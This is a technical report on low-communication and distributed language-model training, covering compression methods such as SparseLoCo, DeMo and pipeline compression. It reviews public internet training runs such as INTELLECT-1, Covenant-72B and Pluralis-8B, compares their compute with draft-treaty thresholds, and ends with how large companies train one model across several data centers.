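Streaming DiLoCo already uses quantization, sending each number with 4 bits instead of the usual 16 or 32. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, went down to 2 bits, which allow only four values. Their software sorts the numbers in an update into four bins, then sends each number's bin label and each bin's average. A model with 512 million parameters ended with a loss of 2.70 whether the replicas sent 2 bits or 32. With 1 bit the loss was 4.79, far too high for a usable language model. Quantization can therefore cut traffic by a factor of about 16 compared with 32-bit numbers, but not much more.

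Sparsification leaves most of the numbers out. The usual method is top-k, where a replica sends only the k largest entries of each block and the receiver treats the rest as zero. When Sarfi and colleagues sent 3% of the entries, the loss was 2.70 with the largest ones and 2.98 with a random selection. The message must also include each entry's position. Going by the message sizes they report, each entry takes about 8.6 bits, 2 for the value and the rest for the position.

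Low-rank compression is possible because a model's parameters sit in large tables, or matrices. The gradient for a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix has 25 million numbers. If most of its content lies along a few directions, the product of a 5,000-by-50 matrix and a 50-by-5,000 matrix approximates it, and a replica needs to send only 500,000 numbers. Pluralis Research, a company that develops methods for training over the internet, used a low-rank method called PowerSGD in an earlier run. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company then dropped it because PowerSGD made the messages small but still required an exchange at every step, and waiting for these exchanges over home connections became the bottleneck.

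### Error feedback

Compression loses information, and with top-k it can lose the same information every time. Error feedback prevents this by having each replica store whatever it did not send and add it to the next update before compressing.

Suppose a replica computes the same four-number update in every round, (5, 3, −2, 1), and may send only the entry furthest from zero:

| Round | Stored remainder plus new update | Entry sent | Remainder carried forward |
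|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, −2, 1 | 5 (first) | 0, 3, −2, 1 |
| 2 | 5, 6, −4, 2 | 6 (second) | 5, 0, −4, 2 |
| 3 | 10, 3, −6, 3 | 10 (first) | 0, 3, −6, 3 |
| 4 | 5, 6, −8, 4 | −8 (third) | 5, 6, 0, 4 |

Without error feedback, the replica would send the 5 four times, and the other three parameters would never change. With it, the third parameter has received its full change of −8 by round 4. The fourth parameter's stored change is growing by 1 each round and will be sent later. Error feedback means that part of what arrives is several rounds old, and it usually also takes memory to store one more number per parameter.

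### DeMo

*DeMo* (Decoupled Momentum Optimization; Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) avoids the extra memory by keeping the unsent remainder in the momentum, a running total of past gradients that most optimizers already store. Each replica keeps its own momentum and never sends all of it. The software cuts the momentum into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers and rewrites each block as a mix of wave patterns, using the same transform as JPEG compression. The replica then sends the strongest few patterns and subtracts them from its momentum. When the researchers switched off the subtraction, replicas kept sending nearly the same entries and training got worse, much as in the example above.

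Models of about 300 million and 1 billion parameters were trained on 100 billion tokens. For the larger model, each chip sent 55 megabytes per step, 44 times less than the 2,417 megabytes sent under ordinary data parallelism. For the smaller model, traffic fell 85-fold. Both did at least as well on three standard tests as conventionally trained models of the same size.

DeMo performed less well when Sarfi and colleagues used it as a baseline. Their 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.83 with DeMo and 2.69 with data parallelism. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because Peng and colleagues used recommended learning rates for their long runs instead of searching for the best ones.

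### SparseLoCo

DeMo still exchanges data at every step. Sarfi and colleagues' SparseLoCo adds DiLoCo's long intervals between exchanges. After its inner steps, each replica adds its outer gradient to the remainder stored from earlier rounds, sends the largest few percent of the entries as 2-bit numbers, and stores the rest for the next round.

Adding top-k to DiLoCo worked badly. The researchers suspect that the outer momentum keeps reapplying the few large entries it has received, which then dominate later updates. SparseLoCo therefore has no outer momentum. The stored remainder seems to do the same job, since it also accumulates past outer gradients. To check this, the researchers gave each DiLoCo replica its own outer momentum and removed the largest quarter of that momentum's entries after every exchange. This gave a loss of 2.761, compared with 2.760 for ordinary DiLoCo and 2.868 for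 DiLoCo without outer momentum.

The main comparison used eight replicas of the 512-million-parameter model and 10 billion tokens. Each total in the fourth column is the message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Exchanges | Size of each message | Total sent per replica | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit, every 15 steps | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
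| DeMo, 0.8% of entries | 2,445 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.1% of entries, every 15 steps | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.8% of entries, every 15 steps | 163 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

Under the easy conditions of eight replicas and 15 steps between exchanges, SparseLoCo came within 0.4% of data parallelism's loss while sending almost 900 times less data. With 32 replicas and 50 steps between exchanges, its best loss was 2.88, better than DiLoCo's 2.93 but 7% above data parallelism's. Closing a gap that size would take roughly four times the compute, according to the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted.

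The gap to data parallelism again seems to shrink as models get larger. With 16 replicas and 50 steps, it was 4.1% at 512 million parameters and 0.9% at 2 billion.

The table also leaves out what each replica has to download. Replicas choose different entries to send, so in the simplest arrangement each replica fetches every other replica's message separately. With 32 replicas sending 17 megabytes each, every replica downloads 533 megabytes, slightly more than a complete 8-bit outer gradient. A developer with many sites would need a server that merges the messages before replicas download them, or a more sophisticated way to combine them in transit.

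### Splitting the model among nodes

During training, a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of at most about 2 billion parameters, while 16 H100s can hold one of roughly 100 billion. Models too large for the hardware have to be split.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers into consecutive groups, called stages, and gives each stage to a different node. A language model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, its activations, which each layer modifies in turn. Each node runs its layers and sends the resulting activations to the node with the next stage. The last node computes the error, and gradients then travel back through the stages so that each node can update its layers. To keep all nodes busy, the system feeds in many passages of text at once.

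*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) describes this as the simplest way to split a model. Fully sharded data parallelism, the common alternative inside data centers, also splits individual layers, so all nodes that share a layer must communicate whenever the model uses it.

Even a pipeline produces heavy traffic. The model that Avraham and colleagues trained has 5,120 activations per token and processes passages of 4,096 tokens, so about 21 million numbers cross each boundary between stages for every passage. At 32 bits each, that is 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send over a 200 Mbit/s connection. A typical node computed for only about 0.3 seconds per transfer, so without compression it would have been idle around 90% of the time. The stages cannot exchange data less often, as DiLoCo does, because a stage cannot start work before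 its input arrives.

Larger models need less bandwidth relative to their computing. Ryabinin and colleagues described this "square-cube law" in their 2023 paper on SWARM, a system for pipeline training on unreliable machines. Doubling the number of activations per token doubles the data that crosses each boundary between stages, but it quadruples the computing, because the matrices inside each layer become twice as wide and twice as high. A node of the same speed then needs only half the bandwidth to stay busy. (The name comes from multiplying two square matrices, where the work grows with the cube of their width and the data with the square.) Putting more layers into each stage also helps, since it adds computing without adding boundaries.

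The law assumes a fixed computing speed. A node with 16 H100s computes the same layers far faster than one consumer card, so it needs a correspondingly faster connection.

SWARM also handles unreliable nodes by having several nodes hold the same stage of the model and sending each piece of work to one that is free. Avraham and colleagues' Agora system does the same, giving faster nodes more work and skipping those that fail.

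### Why errors build up between stages

Compressing the activations passed between pipeline stages is riskier than compressing the gradients exchanged between replicas. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky, 2026) points out that replicas' compression errors are independent, so they can partly cancel in the average. In a pipeline, one stage's distorted output is the next stage's input, and the gradients passed back are distorted too.

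*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers if the weights and activations are large enough. For example, if each stage made an incoming error 1.5 times larger, an error at the first of eight boundaries would be 17 times larger by the last. In the paper's tests, an eight-layer model failed to train with 100-fold top-k or low-rank compression. It also failed with quantization, which cannot compress that much.

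Their own method, which Pluralis calls Protocol Models, changes the model so that there is less to send. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, so the activations at any boundary are the token's starting values plus the outputs of all layers so far. Ramasinghe and colleagues restrict every layer's output to combinations of the same 40 directions, in a model with 4,096 activations per token. The sum of the outputs is then also a combination of those 40 directions.

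Every node has a copy of a fixed part of the starting values. Before sending activations, a node subtracts this part and describes what remains with 40 numbers, from which the receiving node rebuilds all 4,096 activations exactly. Gradients travel back in the same compressed form. This makes the transfer about 100 times smaller and adds no error that could build up.

With this method, a 2-billion-parameter model trained over 80 Mbit/s connections at 592 tokens per second, compared with 603 over data-center links and 36 over the same slow connections without compression. An 8-billion-parameter model split among 64 chips in four regions of the world, with links as slow as 60 Mbit/s, trained as fast as it did within one region and 13 times faster than without compression.

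Studies disagree on how much the restriction reduces model quality. Avraham and colleagues' model has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, compared with about 12 billion for an unrestricted model of the same shape. Ramasinghe and colleagues nevertheless report no loss of quality. After 12 billion tokens, their restricted 640-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.53, compared with 12.61 for an unrestricted one. But Janson and colleagues found substantially lower accuracy at equal numbers of tokens. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adapted version raised the loss by 2.2% at only eightfold compression.

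The two critical papers share two authors, and all the favourable results come from Pluralis. The company's public run does not settle the question, because the centralized run it was compared with used the same compression.

Janson and colleagues propose learning a separate set of directions for each boundary during training. At 16-fold compression, their 150-million-parameter model stayed within about 0.08 of the uncompressed loss. Moderate compression therefore looks achievable with a small increase in loss, but it remains unclear how much 100-fold compression would raise the loss of a large model.

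### Reinforcement learning spreads more easily

After pretraining, in which a model learns from existing text, developers often improve the model with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. According to Epoch AI, generating the attempts takes more chip time than learning from them. The model writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of the generation time fetching parameters from memory.

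A node that only generates attempts sends back text rather than exchanging gradients, and an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes. The node also needs less memory than a training node, because it stores the parameters but not the optimizer's numbers. The large transfer is the updated model, which is 64 gigabytes for 32 billion parameters at 16 bits and takes about nine minutes over a 1 Gbit/s connection.

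Asynchronous reinforcement learning removes most of the waiting, because nodes keep generating with an older version of the model, often two to five updates old, while the new one downloads. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way. The generating nodes did four times as much computing as the training nodes, partly because the developers discarded groups of attempts from which the model could learn nothing.

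About four fifths of the computing in such a run can thus happen on nodes that hardly communicate. A treaty body would count far less training compute if it left that part out.

### Which savings multiply

Savings multiply when they reduce the same traffic in different ways. SparseLoCo reduces traffic by a factor of almost 900 by making 15 times fewer exchanges and sending messages 59 times smaller. Overlapping transfers with training, as in Streaming DiLoCo, can be combined with these savings because it reduces waiting time, not the amount of data.

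The savings from compression and from longer intervals between exchanges are not fully independent, though. With 15 steps between exchanges, SparseLoCo did best when it sent about 3% of the entries. With 50 steps, it did best at around 12%, and the loss was still higher (2.78 against 2.70). An outer gradient that covers more steps contains more useful information to send, so longer intervals reduce traffic by less than their length suggests.

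Pipeline compression reduces the activations and gradients sent between the stages of one replica, while the traffic between replicas is separate. A 900-fold saving between replicas and a 100-fold saving between stages therefore can't be multiplied into a 90,000-fold saving. A node that takes part in both exchanges has to handle both kinds of traffic, and the slower exchange can delay the run.

Epoch AI multiplies several factors to estimate how far these methods could go. INTELLECT-1 sent 8-bit numbers every 100 steps. With the same traffic, sending only a quarter of the numbers, at 4 bits each, would in theory allow a model eight times as large, which would usually take 64 times the compute to train. This calculation leaves out the data needed to identify which numbers were sent. Marking each parameter as sent or not sent takes one bit, and the values themselves also average one bit per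 parameter, so the saving shrinks from eightfold to about fourfold. But SparseLoCo's messages were 30 times smaller than those of 8-bit DiLoCo, even with this data included, so the overall estimate does not look too optimistic. Epoch AI also warns that developers have not tested many of these techniques at scale or together.

| Combination | Largest test of model quality | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming DiLoCo: long intervals, 4-bit numbers, overlapping transfers | 1 billion parameters, 2 replicas | Same loss as data parallelism |
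| SparseLoCo: long intervals, top-k, 2-bit numbers, error feedback | 2 billion parameters, 16 replicas | Loss 0.9% higher than with data parallelism |
| SparseLoCo without quantization, plus eightfold pipeline compression | 1 billion parameters, 2 replicas | Loss 5.9% higher than without pipeline compression |
| 100-fold pipeline compression, plus averaging 5% of the parameters every 20 steps (Agora) | 8.6 billion parameters | Close to a centralized run with the same compression |

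The third combination comes from Obeidi and colleagues, who simulated the link speeds. With 512 million parameters and eight replicas, the penalty was 3.8% at eightfold compression and 8.1% at about 100-fold. Training on 20% more tokens closed a little over half of the 3.8% gap. The penalty at eightfold compression fell from 3.8% to 3.3% when half of the replicas had fast internal links and did not compress. A run that mixed large sites with groups of small ones would therefore lose somewhat less quality than one with only small sites.

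A 72-billion-parameter run has since used SparseLoCo, but Sarfi and colleagues say that training a matching model conventionally would have been too expensive. The evidence above 10 billion parameters shows that such runs work, but not how much quality they lose to compression.

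## What have public training runs over the internet achieved?

Since 2024, several companies have trained language models over ordinary internet connections, usually in public and with outside contributors. The largest by compute is still Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026. It took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, almost half the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training, and about a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

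### OpenDiLoCo and INTELLECT-1

Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) of Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, published *OpenDiLoCo*, an open-source version of DiLoCo. They used it to train a model with 1.1 billion parameters on four nodes of eight H100s each, in Canada, Finland and two American states, connected at 127 to 935 Mbit/s. Each node trained alone for 500 steps, which took about 67.5 minutes. Merging then took about five minutes, or 6.9% of the total time. The faster nodes also had to wait for the slowest.

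To measure the loss of quality, the researchers trained models of the same size with equal compute. Data parallelism reached a perplexity of 10.52. DiLoCo with four replicas reached 10.76 when they merged every 125 steps and 11.14 when they merged every 500, the interval used in the international run. Closing these gaps would take roughly 1.2 and 1.7 times the compute, respectively, on the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted. A full run of this kind takes about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the amount at which the draft treaty's monitoring begins.

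Prime Intellect's next run passed that mark. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how 30 companies and individuals contributed machines to train a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens between October 10 and November 22, 2024. The run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Each node had eight H100s, half the draft treaty's limit for an undeclared cluster. The run began with four nodes and grew to as many as 14, or 112 H100s, in up to eight data centers across North America, Europe and Asia.

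Each node trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then exchanged outer gradients with the others as 8-bit numbers. Together, these measures cut traffic 400-fold compared with sending 32-bit gradients at every step. Connection speeds ranged from 500 Mbit/s to 4 Gbit/s and changed unpredictably. The nodes passed their updates around a ring, so one slow link delayed them all. The software therefore kept measuring the connections and tried to order the nodes so that the slowest link was as fast as possible.

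| Location of nodes | Median time per exchange | Share of time computing | Share of the chips' peak speed used |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

Without any communication between nodes, the chips would have reached 43.3% of their peak speed, so even the global arrangement reduced output by only about a sixth.

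These percentages cover only the normal cycle of training and merging. When a node joined, which happened every few days, the others usually paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model. Once, four of twelve nodes dropped out together, and the team had to restart from a saved copy. The time lost to such interruptions can be estimated. The run reached step 74,700 about 80% of the way through, which implies about 93,000 steps in total. At 38 minutes per 100 steps, that is about 25 days of computing in a run that lasted 42. Exchanges account for at most five of the remaining days. The rest presumably went into pauses, restarts and repairs, so a developer planning such a run should expect to lose much more time than the 4% to 17% in the table.

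### Reinforcement learning with INTELLECT-2

In May 2025, Prime Intellect turned to reinforcement learning, in which most nodes need little bandwidth. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes this as the first large reinforcement learning experiment on a permissionless network, which anyone with suitable hardware could join without the developer's approval. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part, compared with 14 at the peak of INTELLECT-1.

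The INTELLECT-2 run is good evidence that hundreds of loosely connected machines can do useful work on one model, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the result, because Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason through problems. Most of INTELLECT-2's ability therefore came from Alibaba's centralized training. Only the difference between the two models could be credited to the distributed run, and a modest difference in benchmark scores can come from how the tests are set up. The draft treaty would apply its lower ban threshold, 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models, to a run like this.

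Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 was a larger project that also used asynchronous reinforcement learning, but its training was centralized. Epoch AI thinks the project's success prepares the way for larger distributed runs. Although Prime Intellect specializes in distributed training, it seems to have found a single site more practical when it could get enough chips there.

### Consilience 40B and Covenant-72B

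The company Nous Research used its own DeMo method to train Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters. Only approved participants could contribute. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) tested a version trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. This version used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored much worse.

Lidin and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Covenant AI, where most of them work, ran the project on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in a digital currency. Anyone could join, but each contributor was expected to have at least eight B200s, a newer NVIDIA chip. Eight B200s are about 18 H100-equivalents, just above the draft treaty's cluster threshold. At least 70 contributors took part in the run. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates each round, and the software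 merged 16.9 of those updates, with a limit of 20 per round.

The peers used SparseLoCo. Each trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in its update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This made the messages 146 times smaller than complete 32-bit updates. An exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing.

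Because the contributors were strangers, the developers had to check their work. A program called a validator applied each update in a sample to the model and measured whether the loss on a small batch of text fell. Every peer had its own share of the training data, so an honest update should help more on that share than on other text. If an update helped more on other text, the peer had probably copied someone else's work or not trained on its data, and it received a negative score. The software also scaled down unusually large updates to stop any one peer from dominating the merged result.

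The developers had planned to reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, on a fixed schedule. Because fewer peers took part than expected, the developers held the rate constant for 13,500 steps so that the model would train on enough text. A single owner of all the nodes would not have this problem with turnout.

#### Two figures that need correcting

Lidin and colleagues report that peers could upload at up to 110 Mbit/s and download at up to 500 Mbit/s, which would suit a fast home connection. But these speeds do not fit the total of 70 seconds they report for uploading and downloading. Each peer sends 64 of every 4,096 numbers, at 14 bits each, so one update for a 72-billion-parameter model is about 16 gigabits. Uploading it at 110 Mbit/s would take more than two minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 other peers at 500 Mbit/s would take about ten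 minutes.

At the printed speeds, the chips would have spent only about 60% of the time computing. The figures the paper quotes for an earlier 8-billion-parameter run show the same mismatch. The numbers roughly fit if the speeds are in megabytes per second, which would make them about 0.9 Gbit/s up and 4 Gbit/s down. Covenant-72B is therefore good evidence for training over data-center internet connections, but doubtful evidence for home ones.

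Epoch AI put the speed of the whole Covenant-72B network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in December 2025, while the run was under way. At that speed, the training would have taken about six days. But the published batch sizes and round times imply about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and at least 80 days. At this slower speed, the same network would need between five and six months to reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

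### Consumer hardware and Pluralis-8B

Until 2026, the largest runs depended on contributors with expensive servers, because every node had to hold a complete copy of the model. Pluralis Research avoids this requirement by splitting the model among the nodes. The company trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with volunteers in 2025, and it trained Pluralis-8B between May 14 and June 23, 2026. Avraham and colleagues report that the 2026 run used 500 billion tokens and 3.08 × 10²² FLOP. Its 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards, joined 669 times and left 607 times. Before the run, the developers set connection requirements of 200 Mbit/s and a round-trip delay of 80 milliseconds.

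The system processed about 170,000 tokens a second, 63% of what H100s with the same total capacity would have processed at a single site. This percentage reflects losses other than waiting for data, so it is not comparable with the 94.5% reported for Covenant-72B. The speed and efficiency imply that the hundreds of volunteers pooled about 41 H100-equivalents, which did the work of about 26 H100s at a single site. Their combined hardware was only moderately larger than the largest cluster the draft treaty would allow anyone to keep undeclared.

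The volunteers did only part of the work. Pluralis ran the first 5,000 steps on its own nodes. After it opened the run to the public, it kept the first and last of the seven pipeline stages on 24 of its own machines. It also supplied four nodes to each stage in between, so the stages that the public helped with always had some dependable machines.

Pluralis also wants to prevent any one contributor from taking the finished model. Each contributor held only one of the model's seven stages, and the developers write that no single party ever has the complete parameters. But Pluralis had nodes in all seven stages and ran the service that saved copies of the model, so it could have assembled the whole model. For a treaty body, this means the run had an identifiable organisation behind it, no matter how many people contributed chips.

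### Larger models, but not larger runs

Some projects have since worked with larger models than Covenant-72B. Macrocosmos, a company that also builds on Bittensor, announced a 100-billion-parameter model in mid-2026. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls it the largest distributed pretraining run over the open internet that the company knows of. It is the largest by parameter count, but the run lasted only about two days and covered 1.1 billion tokens. It used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/600 of Covenant-72B's compute. Macrocosmos stopped the run to save money and describes it as a demonstration of the system.

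The run is useful as a demonstration. The company split the model into 16 stages and ran three replicas on 48 A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, in five American data centers. The median connection carried 856 Mbit/s up and 1,322 Mbit/s down. The developers compressed the activations 64-fold, which kept the system training 81.8% of the time. While training, it ran about 65% as fast as the same chips would have in one place. But it processed only about 9,000 tokens a second. A model of this size usually needs about 2 trillion tokens, which would take seven years at that rate.

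The company 0G also promotes DiLoCoX, which it says has scaled to 107 billion parameters. 0G describes DiLoCoX as a general training framework, whereas Covenant-72B is a model that people can download.

An even larger run, to train a trillion-parameter model, was due in May 2026, but there is no sign that it took place. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (BlockEden.xyz, 2026) reported the plan in April, shortly after Covenant AI had left Bittensor. The remaining community had promised the model and given a new name, "Teutonic", to the part of the network that trained Covenant-72B. Even this article, published by a company that sells blockchain services, called the deadline "marketing-grade".

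Teutonic did produce a much smaller model that summer, through a different process. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, contributors competed from June 2 to August 10, 2026, to improve a 10-billion-parameter model. Each trained the best version so far further, and the result replaced that version if its loss was reliably lower. Only 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded, so most of the competitors' compute added nothing to the final model. This process needs no low-communication method, because contributors pass on only complete versions of the model. A treaty body would still have to add up the successful contributions of many owners to find out how much training the model had received. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a 110-billion-parameter successor before training, when its parameters were still random numbers.

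Covenant-72B therefore remains the largest public run by compute, the quantity that the proposed treaties and existing laws count.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP | Share of the draft treaty's 10²⁴ ban threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 6% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 29% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 48% |
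| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 3% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 0.07% |

All the runs except Orion-100B fall in the draft treaty's monitored range of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP. None would have been illegal if the developers had asked for approval and accepted monitoring. The draft counts networked chips in different places as one cluster, so the same four runs would have exceeded its limit for undeclared clusters. Orion-100B's 48 A100s are equivalent to about 15 H100s, just below that limit. Existing law is much more permissive. California's threshold is about 200 times Covenant-72B's total compute, and GPT-5's estimated compute is about 140 times that total.

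### How good the models are

None of the large runs had a matching control model trained at one site on the same data without communication-saving methods. Pluralis trained a reference model centrally, but with the same compression. The remaining evidence comes from comparisons with models that also differ in other ways.

Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on several models. MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice exam questions, so guessing scores about 25%. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. The compute figures follow from the models' sizes and token counts.

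| Model | Where trained | Total FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% | 70.3% | 44.8% |
| Llama 2 7B (Meta) | One cluster | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7% | 76.2% | 45.1% |
| Consilience | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 63.7% | 31.1% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 80.6% | 56.8% |
| K2 65B (LLM360) | One cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 82.9% | 53.8% |
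| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | One cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 84.3% | 57.4% |

Covenant-72B did about as well as K2 with slightly less compute, and came close to Llama 2 70B with little more than half the compute. This is impressive for a run on strangers' machines, but it does not prove that nothing was lost by distributing the training. Developers have learned a lot about choosing training data since Llama 2 came out in 2023. Covenant-72B also had a final training phase on 14 billion tokens of selected material, more than a quarter of it examples of following instructions. Lidin and colleagues attribute its lower scores on some tests mainly to differences in data and training recipes, which could also explain its higher scores.

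Covenant-72B was then trained further as a chat assistant, and its results were again mixed. It beat the chat versions of K2 and Llama 2 70B on competition mathematics (26.3%, against 19.1% and 10.7%) and on following instructions, but it scored lower than both on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (55.0%, against 69.8% and 63.2%). Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

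INTELLECT-1 looks weaker. In Jaghouar and colleagues' own tests, it scored 37.5% on MMLU when given five sample questions first. Meta's original Llama models, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. On HellaSwag, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3%, below the smaller Llama's 78.2%. Epoch AI's capability score, which combines many tests, puts INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a centrally trained model from about the same time that used a similar amount of compute. These comparisons suggest that training over the internet reduced performance moderately at most, though a poor choice of data would produce the same pattern.

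Consilience is the clearest disappointment. Its MMLU score is no better than guessing, and Llama 2 7B beat it on all seven of Lidin and colleagues' tests with less than a third of the compute. Compression may have contributed to the poor results, since DeMo also did worse than data parallelism in Sarfi and colleagues' experiments. But the run was still in progress, and some of its data was in languages other than English, which these tests do not measure. Lidin and colleagues also had an interest in showing that their own model was better. Consilience still shows that a developer can use a lot of compute over the internet and get a poor model, so a model may be considerably less capable than its total training FLOP suggests.

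### Public projects on mostly rented machines

Most of these runs linked data-center machines over the internet. Prime Intellect rented OpenDiLoCo's nodes from four cloud companies, and INTELLECT-1 and Orion-100B also ran in data centers. BlockEden.xyz writes that people trained Covenant-72B over home internet connections, but the traffic calculation suggests much faster links, and a server with eight B200s costs about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz. Among the larger runs, only Pluralis-8B relied mainly on consumer hardware, and it used the least compute of the four that reached the draft treaty's monitored range.

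The developers also did not try to hide their runs. Prime Intellect published a map of INTELLECT-1's nodes and thanked the contributors by name. Pluralis showed the number, status and geographic distribution of its nodes on a public website. Covenant AI's peers registered on a public blockchain and stored their updates online with one company, Cloudflare, where all participants could see them. An inspector could have found any of these projects by reading their announcements, so their success is not evidence about whether a secret run of the same size would escape notice.

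Each project also had some central control. In Pluralis-8B, a service run by Pluralis checked each new node's hardware and software, assigned the node a stage and issued it short-lived credentials. Pluralis could remove a node by refusing to renew its credentials. Covenant-72B depended on the validator to choose which updates to merge.

But this kind of control may be easy to replace. When Covenant AI's founder, Samuel Dare, left Bittensor in April 2026, he accused one of its co-founders of controlling the network centrally. BlockEden.xyz reports that other participants soon used the company's published code to restart its three parts of the network. Covenant-72B had already been finished, so nobody has yet tested whether a large run would survive losing its operator halfway through.

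A government or company that owned all the nodes in a secret run would avoid several of these projects' difficulties. It would not have to check strangers' work, pay them to stay or adjust the training schedule to their turnout. But it would have to obtain every chip itself, whereas Covenant AI had at least 70 contributors who brought their own.

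## How do large companies train one model across several data centers?

Public projects rely on ordinary internet connections, but a large AI company can buy or lease optical fiber between its own data centers and reserve it for training. With enough fiber, the sites can exchange complete gradients at every step, as chips in one building do. The company then gets the same model it would get from a single site, without the loss of quality that DiLoCo or compression can cause. Training takes longer, but not much longer in the published cases.

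### From neighboring buildings to 1,000 kilometers

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on chips in several data centers. *Gemini* (2023) reports that the company's network was fast enough for ordinary synchronous training. According to *multicluster training*, an overview on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, Google grouped its own AI chips, called TPUs, into "superpods" of 4,096. Each superpod held one replica of the model, and the superpods exchanged gradients within and between data centers.

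Google used the same approach for Gemini 2.5, with several groups of 8,960 newer chips each. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) reports that the chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, and attributes the rest to hardware failures and the resulting reconfigurations. The data centers may have been close together, however. Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, estimates that the run needed between 2 and 20 such groups and suspects that they were in two to four nearby buildings.

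OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5, according to Lockwood's overview, but the distance between them does not appear to be public.

Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several, according to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026). The links between buildings carry only a third to an eighth of what the chips could send at full speed, so Meta had to choose which traffic would cross them. Splitting individual layers among chips requires an exchange after every one or two matrix multiplications, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Meta keeps that traffic within one part of a building. Between buildings it uses data parallelism, which tolerates slow links because most of the exchange can happen while the chips are still computing. Only 11.3% of all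 traffic crosses between buildings.

Li and colleagues also write that Meta considers only lossless methods, which leave the result of training unchanged, because other methods would make the model harder to develop and debug. A company with enough fiber thus has a reason to avoid DiLoCo even where it would save money.

In the most informative long-distance test, NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 on 3,072 chips, first with all of them in one Chicago data center and then with half of them in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel there and back. The chips reached 51% of their peak speed when they were all at one site and 49% when they were split between two, so the split reduced training speed by about 4%.

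NVIDIA's software trains one model across data centers by exchanging gradients in stages. The chips in each data center first add up their gradients, so only the combined result has to cross the link between data centers. Each data center then sends the total to its own chips. The software also splits the transfer into chunks and sends them while the chips are computing. NVIDIA was advertising its own software, and its test used 3,072 chips, a small cluster by 2026 standards, but the test does show that a distance of 1,000 km doesn't by itself prevent this kind of training.

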